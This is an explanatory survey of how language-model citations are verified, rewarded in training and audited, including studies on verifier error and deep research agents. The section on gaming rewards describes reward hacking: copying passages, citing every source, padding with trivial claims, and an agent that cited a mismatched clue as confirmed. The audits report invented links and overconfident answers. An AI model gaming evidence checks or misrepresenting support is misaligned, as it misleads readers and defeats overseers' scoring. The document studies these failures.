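- **Claims of absence.** A lawyer may correctly write that no court has ruled on a question, although no single passage says so. The *GANDR* tool has no proper verdict for such claims. GopherCite's single-quotation format had the same trouble.
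- **Silence and contradiction.** A source that omits a claim is different from one that contradicts it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), where a judge compared claims with Wikipedia and other web pages, human experts disagreed with it most often about claims it had marked as refuted.
- **Borderline wording.** In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator had accepted. The judges' instructions included a category for overstated claims, which GPT-5.2 applied more strictly than the annotator did. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient than the other judges.

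Borderline wording is less clearly an error than the other cases. For example, reasonable people can disagree about whether "aspirin may cause bleeding" in a source supports "aspirin causes bleeding" in an answer.

### How well verifiers agree with people

Raw agreement can be misleading, because a verifier that accepts every claim will agree with people 90% of the time if 90% of the claims are good. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

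Gao and colleagues found that TRUE agreed with people on 85% of recall decisions (κ = 0.70) and 78% of precision decisions (κ = 0.53). Agreement was lower on precision largely because the entailment model could not recognise partial support. When TRUE flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66% of the time.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer language models as judges of citations. The researchers used 19 kinds of edit to alter about 60% of the cited claims in a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. Some edits changed a date or reversed a cause and its effect, and others linked to a real page on the wrong topic. The judges had to decide whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For example, one altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited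 a calculus textbook that calls it infinite, so the source was relevant but did not support the claim.

The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a citation, with two decisions per pair, or 1,248 in total. Six language models proposed the correct labels. A human reviewer checked all the labels and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed.

On support, the eight judges' κ ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and their F1 scores from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that were good with the share of good claims that the judge accepted. The margins of error overlapped for all eight, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

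Most of the judges' errors came from being too strict. They rejected at least 86% of altered claims, even for the subtlest kinds of edit, but also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that their sources supported. The judges therefore look promising for catching bad citations but not for accurately counting good ones.

F1 can make a judge of relevance look better than it is when most sources are relevant. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 for relevance, at 0.91, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 0.70. Because 79.3% of the sources were relevant, a judge that accepted every source without reading it would score 0.88, higher than six of the eight models, but its κ would be 0. The instructions were also ambiguous because they asked whether a relevant source provided "supporting information", and some judges rejected sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

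These results come from a single document designed to be difficult, in which only about 115 claims (18.4%) had support. Two of the tested models had also helped propose the correct labels. Leung and colleagues argue that this does not explain their findings about cost, but a second human reviewer would have made the labels more convincing.

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) questioned whether support is the right thing to measure. They collected 1,200 answers from four language models. For each answer, three annotators read all ten passages the model had been given, proposed changes to the citations and rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5. Agreement between their ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. This measure is similar to κ but allows more than two raters.

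Annotators traced 87% of statements to the retrieved passages. The rest repeated the question, followed from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge. ALCE would count an uncited "I cannot find an answer" as a failure, while Xu and colleagues leave such statements out. They also compute two scores. Llama-3-70b did better than GPT-4o on the one that penalises missing citations (0.91 to 0.90) and worse on the one that ignores uncited statements (0.93 to 0.95).

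ALCE's recall score had a correlation of 0.41 with the annotators' ratings of individual statements. A similar score that used GPT-4o as the judge reached 0.61, and Xu and colleagues' own method reached 0.73. Part of this difference arises because the annotators were rating more than support. Their guidelines also covered redundancy and credibility, so a film script that correctly explains inertia would get a lower rating than a physics book. The low correlation for ALCE therefore does not show that TRUE was often wrong about support.

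The table compares agreement across five studies. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a judge sorted citations along five dimensions, with 200 human-labelled samples for each.

| Study | Verifier's task | Agreement between people | Verifier's κ with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Recall and precision | not given | 0.70 and 0.53 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Full, partial or no support from a quotation | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
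| *Verified Misguidance* | Five classifications of citations | at least 0.81 (alpha) | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *GANDR* | Four verdicts on legal claims | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Leung and colleagues | Support in an altered report | one reviewer | 0.58 to 0.70 |

The legal tool often agreed with the annotators that a claim lacked support but labelled the problem differently. Among the claims on which both annotators agreed, the tool marked 35 as "miscited", and the annotators gave only 15 of those the same label. Since the annotators agreed well with each other, vague definitions probably don't fully explain the mismatch. A good result on short quotations is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will work well on legal reasoning or long web pages.

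### What a verifier's errors do to a score

An error rate does more than add noise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how it shifts the average. Let θ be the true share of claims with support, q₁ the share of good claims that the verifier accepts and q₀ the share of bad claims that it rejects. The score it reports will on average be

measured score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

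Leung and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted 82% of the claims that had support and 14% of those that didn't. At those rates, if 90 of 100 claims have support, it accepts about 74 of the 90 and one of the other 10, so the measured share of supported claims is 75% instead of 90%. If only 10 have support, it accepts about 8 of them and 13 of the other 90, so the measured share is 21% instead of 10%.

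GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge in the same test, accepted only 53% of claims with support and about 2% of those without. The two judges had almost the same κ (0.58 and 0.59), but they would report very different scores:

| True share of claims with support | GPT-5.4-mini reports | GPT-OSS-120B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 7% |
| 50% | 48% | 28% |
| 90% | 75% | 48% |

A reported score of 48% could mean that 50% or 90% of the claims have support, depending on the judge. Judging errors also make systems look more alike. Two systems with true scores of 50% and 90% would appear 27 points apart with the first judge and 20 with the second, instead of 40.

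If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true share:

θ = (measured score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For GPT-5.4-mini's 75%, this gives (0.75 + 0.86 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.82 − 1), or about 90%. Researchers need a sample of claims labelled by people to estimate the error rates. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the verifier accepts 90% of good items and rejects 70% of bad ones. Getting a margin narrower than 10 points from end to end then takes about 200 labels, however many answers the verifier scores.

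The correction works only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. Error rates from Leung and colleagues' altered report may not hold for ordinary reports. They may also differ between two systems being compared, for example if one quotes its sources and the other paraphrases them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, because even a small remaining bias can make the worse of two nearly tied models score higher.

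TRUE misjudged about 15% of statements on recall, but its average recall score for ChatGPT on one set of questions was 75.3%, close to the 74.7% from human raters. The errors mostly cancelled out because TRUE wrongly accepted about as many statements as it wrongly rejected. That balance would change if the system being scored were much better or worse.

The errors stop cancelling out when people use the score to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the same questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the verifier had overrated. Using such scores as training rewards carries the same risk on a larger scale. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a fifth of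 the total reward.

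## Training on automatic scores of evidence

WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes per comparison, and newer training runs need far more feedback than people could give at that pace. Zhu and colleagues' research agent, DeepRubric-8B, wrote 71,680 reports during training, and each one needed a score. At ten minutes per report, scoring them would have taken people almost 12,000 hours.

A reward model can score answers in bulk, but it needs fresh human comparisons as the model being trained changes. GopherCite's reward model scored each answer as a whole, so it couldn't show which part was bad. An automatic verifier needs no new ratings and can score every sentence and citation separately. But it checks only whether a source supports a claim, so it can miss a useless answer that a human rater would notice. Most designs therefore combine the evidence score with another measure, usually a check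 that the answer is correct.

### Keeping only the answers that pass

The simplest design uses the verifier as a filter. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, started with only four example answers with citations. They produced the rest of their training data in a loop:

1. A language model writes several answers to each question from a set of retrieved passages. Software adds variants of these answers with different citations.
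2. A factual-consistency model, which estimates whether a passage supports a sentence, scores each answer for citation recall, citation precision and the share of expected facts it contains.
3. Answers that pass a threshold on all three scores become training examples.
4. The language model trains on them, and the loop repeats until the share of passing answers stops rising.

The consistency model, AlignScore, has 355 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the language models it helped to train.

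Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so a word like "of" counts as much as a person's name. Aly and colleagues changed this by weighting the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ w_t × log p(y_t)

Here n is the number of tokens in the training answer, and p(y_t) is the probability the model gives token t. The weight w_t runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much the token affects the consistency model's verdict. The researchers computed this weight from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the parts of the input according to each part's effect on it. Citation markers always have a weight of 1.

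On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions from the ALCE benchmark, the best of the three models had a citation F1 (recall and precision combined) of 55.6 when prompted with examples. Fine-tuning on the four examples raised this to 62.6, and the full method raised it to 81.5.

These gains are more credible because AlignScore did the filtering and a different verifier, TRUE, did the final scoring. When Aly and colleagues used TRUE for both in a smaller experiment, the F1 was 81.9, compared with 74.0 when AlignScore did the filtering, even though AlignScore performed slightly better on a separate test of verifiers. The researchers think the model picked up TRUE's biases in training, which raised its score when TRUE evaluated it. A study that trains and tests with the same verifier probably overstates its results.

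### A reward for each sentence and each citation

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used TRUE for both training and testing. They took LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, and first had it imitate ChatGPT's answers with citations. They then rewarded three things, each with +0.2 for success and −0.2 for failure:

- each item on a list of key facts, if the answer includes it
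- each sentence, if its cited passages support it
- each citation, if it contributes to that support.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a citation goes to its closing bracket, the reward for a sentence to its last token, and the reward for key facts to the end of the answer.

In the aspirin example used for citation recall and precision, leaving the key facts aside, statements 1 and 2 have full support and earn 0.2 each, while statements 3 and 4 lose 0.2 each. Citations A and B earn 0.2 each, and C and D lose 0.2 each. The total is zero, so a single overall reward would treat the answer as neutral. With separate rewards, statement 3, the unsupported advice to stop taking aspirin, receives its own reward of −0.4.

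The researchers also tried rejection sampling. The model writes an answer sentence by sentence, software keeps the highest-scoring partial answers at each step, and the model then trains on the highest-scoring finished answer. This generally helped more than reinforcement learning, and using both worked best. The table compares separate rewards with a single overall reward, using both methods in each case.

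| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT only | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Adding one overall reward | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Adding separate rewards | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

The absolute gains may be inflated because TRUE was used in both training and evaluation. The comparison between the two kinds of reward is more reliable, since both used TRUE in training.

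Huang and colleagues found that rewarding only correctness or only citations was not enough. When they kept only the reward for key facts, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5%, and the answers contained just one percentage point more of the expected facts. When they kept only the citation rewards, the citations improved slightly but the answers left more out. On questions that ask for a list, the share of expected items fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

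On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on, the share of sentences with support rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of correct claims barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. The trained model also wrote 14% fewer sentences, so part of the rise in support may have come from leaving out sentences it could not support. Aly and colleagues found a larger gain in accuracy in short biographies, where their method raised citation recall from 69.3% to 92.7% and factual accuracy from 78.7% to 83.4%.

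Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from their best model. Of the citation errors they found, 63% were misreadings of a passage, 32% were irrelevant citations and 5% were mix-ups between passages. These percentages fit a total of 19 errors. In some cases no retrieved passage was relevant, and the model seemed to answer from memory and cite one of the passages anyway.

### Rewards that do not test support

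A reward can avoid a verifier's errors by measuring something simpler. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, rewarded models for quoting trusted documents word for word. Their method, Quote-Tuning, measures how much of each answer is quoted, using a fast lookup that checks whether text appears in a trusted collection. It then trains models to prefer answers with more quotation. The models quoted from memory, since the documents were in their original training data. After training, they quoted up to 130% more from high-quality documents while maintaining the quality of their answers.

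The lookup is much harder to fool than an entailment model, but like the software that kept GopherCite's quotations exact, it doesn't check whether a quotation supports the answer.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the paper that a scientist had cited at a given point in an article. The model received a reward of 1 for choosing that paper and 0 for any other. Training on 350 examples raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%. Because the reward depends only on matching the scientist's choice, the model gets 0 for choosing an equally good paper and 1 for choosing a paper that the scientist misread. Choi and colleagues present their method as a first stage, to be followed by a check that the chosen paper supports the claim.

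SelfCite, a method from 2025, tests a citation by removing the cited text. If the model would have written the same statement without that text, the passage probably had little influence on the statement. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than an entailment score does, although a model can depend heavily on a passage it has misread.

Citations can also improve without any evidence reward. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed how a model represents citation numbers internally. A marker such as "3" normally carries no information about the third document, so they replaced its representation with the average representation of that document's tokens. Citation quality was on average 5.8% higher than with the best earlier method they tested.

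### Rewarding a complete chain of evidence

Search agents that look for short, hard-to-find answers usually train on an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows what this reward can miss. One of its questions starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations, leads through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway, and finally asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained on outcomes recognised the road from the last few clues, cited two Wikipedia pages and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". The outcome reward gives this answer full marks, although the agent never worked out that the city was Kingston, Ontario.

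Such shortcuts can fail on harder questions. Another question asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped with a novel. The same agent did not find the spy and chose David Ignatius, an American columnist who writes spy novels, citing a page confirming that he is American. The claim was true and the citation supported it, but the journalist in the question was Australian.

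Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, also scores how much of the chain an agent has documented. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, called rubrics, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. A shortened version of the road question could have five:

| Rubric | Names to find |
|---|---|
| 1. A foundation raises money for a hospital. | foundation, hospital |
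| 2. The hospital moved into a former college in a city. | hospital, city |
| 3. The city has a bus terminal with access to a highway. | city, highway |
| 4. A scenic road was once part of the highway. | highway, road |
| 5. A public body took over the road in the early 1970s. | road, public body |

The public body is the answer to the question. A judge, which is another language model, helps to score each attempt in three steps:

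1. **Entity identification.** The judge reads the agent's final response and notes which names it gives. A rubric goes forward only if the response gives all of its names.
2. **Support by cited pages.** Software collects the text that the agent saw from the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 web addresses. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each rubric once the names are filled in.
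3. **Connectivity.** Starting from the final answer, software moves from one supported rubric to the next through the names they share. Rubrics that it cannot reach do not count.

The rubric score is the share of all rubrics that pass. The shortcut above would pass rubrics 4 and 5, for a score of 2/5, or 0.4.

Suppose a second attempt also finds the foundation, the hospital and the city, but cites nothing about the bus terminal. It supports four rubrics, but nothing connects the city to the highway, so rubrics 1 and 2 drop out and it also scores 0.4. A third attempt that documents rubrics 2 to 5 scores 0.8. The connectivity check denies the second attempt credit for two supported rubrics, but without the check an agent could earn credit by naming any hospital with a foundation and citing its website.

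The final reward combines the rubric score with the outcome:

R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × (r / r_max)

O is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, r is the attempt's rubric score, and r_max is the best score among attempts at the same question. The weight α is 0.3. If the best score is 0.8, the shortcut's normalised score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The third attempt receives 1. An attempt with a wrong answer receives 0, however good its citations are.

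How strongly this discourages shortcuts depends on the other attempts. The training algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent try each question eight times and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the eight attempts are wrong, the average is at most 0.5, so a shortcut that receives 0.85 still becomes more likely. It becomes less likely only when the average is above 0.85, which requires nearly all attempts to be right. If every attempt takes the same shortcut, the best rubric score in the group is the shortcut's own 0.4, so they all receive 1. Training therefore discourages shortcuts most on questions that the agent can usually answer and sometimes documents well.

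### What the combined reward changed

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take a lot of searching to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that a 30-billion-parameter model answered correctly. The columns differ in how much text the agent could take in while working on a question.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
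| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Combined reward | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Reinforcement learning used a limit of 64,000 tokens. The outcome reward helped at that limit but not when the agent was allowed more tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts, noting that agents trained on outcomes made fewer searches and page visits as training went on. With the combined reward, the number of searches and visits fell at first and then kept rising.

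The drop from 20.5% to 18.9% is small and could be chance, since the researchers repeated the tests on three smaller benchmarks but not on BrowseComp. The advantage of the combined reward over the outcome reward is more convincing because it appeared on all four benchmarks, at both text lengths, and with a smaller 4-billion-parameter model.

Agents trained with the combined reward also documented their answers somewhat better. In a set of BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the 30B model had solved, each question had an average of 10.1 rubrics. Before reinforcement learning, an average of 4.5 passed all three steps. Training with the outcome reward lowered this to 4.0, while training with the combined reward raised it to 5.2. Even the best version documented only about half of the chain behind its correct answers, and a reader would have to take the rest on trust.

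To test the judge, the researchers reviewed 164 of its decisions on support and agreed with 95.1%. These decisions came from only ten attempts, all made by the model before reinforcement learning. The judge could be less reliable on a model that has learned over thousands of attempts what the judge accepts.

### Evidence in diagnosis and law

Zhang and colleagues gave no reward for good evidence when the answer was wrong. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose differently in *EvidenceRL*. They trained models to suggest diagnoses, with reasons, for heart patients in intensive care, and to answer multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam.

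For a patient, an entailment model compares the reasoning with the main complaint and one other section of the medical record at a time, such as the physical examination or a scan. Each comparison produces a support score:

support = P(record entails reasoning) − P(record contradicts reasoning)

This runs from −1 to 1. The grounding score g is the value furthest from zero across all sections, and the reward is

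reward = f + c + 2 × (g + 1)/2

where f is 1 if the output has the right format and c is the share of suggested diagnoses that are correct. Wrong diagnoses with fully supported reasoning can earn 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Correct diagnoses whose reasoning the record contradicts earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Tamo and colleagues chose the double weight deliberately, because grounding was their main aim. But a wrong diagnosis with convincing evidence is also the kind of error that a non-expert is least likely to catch.

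Taking the value furthest from zero can also hide conflicting evidence. If the physical examination supports the reasoning at 0.9 and a scan contradicts it at −0.8, the grounding score is 0.9. Tamo and colleagues report the average as a separate measure, which in this case would be 0.05.

With Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, the F1 score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the grounding score (multiplied by 100) rose from 47.6 to 78.2. Fine-tuning on worked examples alone raised the F1 score to 49.1 but lowered grounding to 36.5, so the evidence reward seems to have contributed mostly to grounding. The diagnosis results are more trustworthy than the grounding results because a separate language model judged the diagnoses, while the grounding test uses the same formula as the reward.

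On the 173 legal test questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Tamo and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it measures whether evidence supports the answer, not whether the model used that evidence to reach it.

### Evidence in long reports

An open-ended report has no single correct answer to check, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics depend on questions built as chains of facts. Zhu and colleagues start from the evidence instead. A language model splits a topic into a tree of about 55 increasingly narrow questions, looking up documents for each one. It then uses the narrowest questions to write one research question and about seven criteria for judging a report on it. The usual method is to write the research question first and then guess what a good report should contain, which can produce criteria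 that miss important points or have little evidence behind them.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers copied 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each copy, such as names, dates and years. Good criteria should give the original a higher score than the altered copy. Criteria from the tree did so for 93.9% of the pairs, compared with 86.8% for criteria written from the question and search results.

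DeepRubric-8B averaged 68.3 across three benchmarks after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size also trained on rubrics, averaged 68.2 after about 9,700 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised DeepRubric-8B's citation precision from 83.9% to 91.5% and its citation recall from 61.4% to 72.2%.

Half of the total reward comes from the criteria, a fifth from citations, a fifth from the output format and a tenth from using the search tools. Support for individual claims makes up 60% of the citation part, and the rest depends on things like whether the references are valid and how they are spread through the report. In a report with 20 claims, losing all support for one of them lowers the total reward by 0.2 × 0.6 / 20 = 0.006. Missing one of seven equally weighted criteria lowers it by 0.5 / 7 ≈ 0.07, about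 12 times as much. The judge sees the documents behind each factual criterion, so it can catch errors on those points. But for everything else in the report, the model gains much more by covering another criterion than by fixing a bad citation.

### How models can game these rewards

Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't make the evidence more useful. Aly and colleagues tried some obvious tricks for raising ALCE's scores on ASQA. One of these scores, fluency, measures how closely the text resembles human writing.

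| Answers | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the trained model | 84.1 | 83.8 | 80.1 |
| Copied from the retrieved passages | 98.2 | 98.7 | 11.8 |
| From the trained model, citing every passage | 75.6 | 36.4 | 80.1 |

Copying scored almost perfectly on citations, as it had for Gao and colleagues. It also captured more of the expected facts, because the copied answers were nearly nine times as long. Only the fluency score revealed the copying, and none of the three tests in Aly and colleagues' own filter measures fluency. Their training may have avoided the problem because the model learned from its own earlier answers, which were mostly ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues did notice their model's answers becoming more extractive, meaning closer to the wording of the passages. A little of this may help readers find the passage more easily.

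An answer that cites everything scores poorly on ALCE because its citation precision is low, but Citation-aware Rubric Rewards does not penalize extra citations. Its judge sees the text of all cited pages together, so one more page can only help, which is why Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 addresses. Their trained agent cited 4.3 pages on average in the BrowseComp analysis. Because the pages are pooled, an agent loses nothing by attaching a citation to the wrong sentence, even though a reader who clicked on it would not find the claim there. DeepRubric's reward also gives a little credit for the number of different sources, up to six.

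A model can also raise its score by filling its answer with trivial claims. In Huang and colleagues' reward, any sentence with one good citation earns 0.4, whether it says that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding or that aspirin is a drug. They limited this by rewarding key facts and by stopping the search for training answers after five sentences on most questions. Part of DeepRubric's citation score excludes cited claims with fewer than four words or 18 characters, but "Aspirin is a widely used drug" would pass that filter. Criteria set in advance are a better defence, because trivial sentences don't satisfy them. A model can also make claims without citing anything, so DeepRubric's judge gives zero to each uncited sentence that it decides needs a citation.

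Zhang and colleagues tested two of their safeguards by removing each from the training of the 4B model, which scored 17.5% on BrowseComp with the full method. Without the connectivity check, it scored 15.1% because the agent learned to satisfy rubrics with facts unrelated to its answer. When wrong answers could also earn rubric rewards, the score fell to 13.3%, below the model's score before reinforcement learning. Some wrong attempts then received above-average rewards, so training made them more likely. This is a reason to be wary of Tamo and colleagues' formula, although accuracy did rise when they used it.

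Some gaming can look like diligence. The agent trained with the combined reward did find the Australian journalist. One clue was that the spy's husband had given himself away to a group of foreign officers, but in the agent's source, an old acquaintance had recognised him. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning, added "but we can cite that" and listed the clue among its confirmed findings. Its answer described the acquaintance accurately, so a reader who compared it closely with the question could have noticed the mismatch, but most readers probably wouldn't, since the clue had a citation like all the others.

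### Ratings by people

None of these scores measures whether people judge answers more accurately when they see the evidence. A high score means a verifier accepted the citations or, in Quote-Tuning's case, that the quoted text exists.

Aly and colleagues asked people to rate 180 answers, half from their method and half from a model fine-tuned on the four examples. Based on these ratings, citation F1 was 91.5 for their method and 72.7 for the fine-tuned model, so the improvement was not limited to the verifier's scores. But the raters found their method's answers to ELI5 questions less informative, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.13. The search often returned poor passages for these questions, and the model trained with their method relied on those passages instead of information stored in its weights.

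The raters judged the citations, but the study did not test whether the citations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing that would take an experiment in which people judge both kinds of answer, with and without the improved citations. The improved citations could make people better or worse at this task, and Aly and colleagues warn that citations can create a false sense of trust.

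## How accurate the citations of current systems are

Many of the training experiments gave the model a fixed set of passages to cite, but commercial systems cite the open web, where pages move, disappear or sit behind paywalls. Since early 2025, journalists, academics and consultants have audited these systems by checking their citations against the sources.

### How a citation can fail

Suppose a model tells the 67-year-old woman that the Task Force advises against starting aspirin at her age, and adds a link. The model may have invented the address, or the page may no longer exist. The link may also open a real page on another topic, such as diabetes screening, or it may open the Task Force's 2016 statement on aspirin, which gives different advice.

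She would discover an invented or dead link as soon as she clicked it, although the error page would look the same either way. She could reject the page on diabetes in a few seconds. She could easily miss the mismatch with the 2016 statement, because the statement has the right author, drug and disease, and she would have to find and read the advice for her age group to notice it.

James Agresti counted errors of all these kinds in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). Just Facts, the research institute he heads, asked paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions about politically disputed facts and requested the web addresses of their sources. The four models gave 419 addresses.

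| What Just Facts found | Sources | What a reader must do to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No trace that the page ever existed | 86 | Open the link |
| Page existed but is gone | 18 | Open the link |
| Page on an unrelated subject | 18 | Glance at the page |
| Page does not answer the question | 77 | Read the page |
| Page contradicts the model's answer | 15 | Read the page |
| Page is itself false | 13 | Know the subject |
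| Valid | 192 (46%) | |

A reader who opened every link and glanced at the page would notice 122 of the 227 faulty sources, but she would have to read the pages to find another 92. The other 13 faults concern whether the information is true rather than whether the source supports the claim.

These shares are probably not typical. Just Facts wrote the questions and answer key and graded the sources itself. It also uploaded the questions in a spreadsheet, which may have encouraged the models to list web addresses from memory. But the models answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly, so they often gave a right answer with a bad source. Agresti doubts that the answers came from the listed sources. If they didn't, the citations were unfaithful as well as inaccurate.

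### Invented and dead links

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, all of which Google could find within its first three results, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address.

The search tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers, and it never declined to answer. Some publishers block the tools' software from reading their sites, which made the test harder. The test also ran each query only once and used the tools in a way that few people do.

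Models that answer without searching the web have to produce web addresses from memory. In an audit called SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the sources that models cite when answering medical questions. According to Everything PR News, a trade publication, GPT-4o and three other models gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time when they couldn't search, and GPT-4o did much better when it could.

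Systems that search the web still cite pages that probably never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

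Deep research agents cited many more web addresses per question than models with ordinary web search, and invented a larger share of them. In a second test, with 168,021 addresses across 32 academic fields, the share that did not open ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Some models had invented every address that failed, but many of the failed addresses from other models had once led to real pages, which suggests that those models had retrieved them.

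Links that do not open are the easiest citation error to fix, because software can test a link without understanding the claim. When Rao and colleagues gave models a link-checking tool and had them correct their own citations, the share of such links fell below 1%. The improvement ranged from 6-fold to 79-fold across models, partly because some used the tool better than others.

### Real sources on the wrong subject

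Checking that links work will not catch a citation to a real paper from an unrelated field. *BizSage* (2026) introduces a system for business research and compares its citations with those of rival systems, using 20 literature surveys from each. The researchers looked up every cited work in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and reviewed by hand any they could not match. They found five invented works from the rival system InternAgent-1.5, two from another rival, EvoScientist, and none among BizSage's 894 citations. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations were also to works from unrelated fields.

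BizSage's developers chose the task and judged relevance themselves, so the comparison may overstate how well their system performs. But the test shows that a system can invent almost no sources and still cite irrelevant ones. A lay reader would probably notice a chemistry paper in a survey of marketing, but may not know whether a paper on blood platelets belongs in an answer about aspirin. It well might, since aspirin acts on platelets.

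*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Almost every record the models cited was real, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim, and another 28.1% supported only part of it. A language model, GLM-5.1, judged support from each paper's title and abstract alone, so it could have missed support elsewhere in the paper. This seems to have made little difference, because the failure rate was 16.1% when a judge read the full text of 149 papers.

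### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

The broadest comparison comes from Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*. They work at PwC, a consultancy, and not at any of the companies whose models they tested. Each of 14 models wrote reports as a deep research agent. Software then matched each statement to its citations and fetched the pages, and each citation went through three tests:

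1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page on the same topic as the statement? A language model decides, using the first 5,000 characters of the page.
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the statement? A language model decides this too, and fails the citation if the page contradicts the statement, leaves it out or leaves the matter uncertain.

The researchers call the third result "factual accuracy", but it measures support, not truth. The table gives eight of the 14 models.

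| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

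GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, and 93.7% of its citations were on topic. But according to the judge, only 47.7% supported the statement they were cited for, so at least 46% were on topic but unsupportive. A reader who clicked on the links and glanced at the pages would have noticed almost none of these errors.

Some features of the test probably made the scores too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one. The paper gives the 5,000-character limit only for the second test, but if the limit also applied to the third, the judge received roughly the first 800 words of each page and could have missed evidence further down, such as the figures on bleeding in the Task Force's recommendation.

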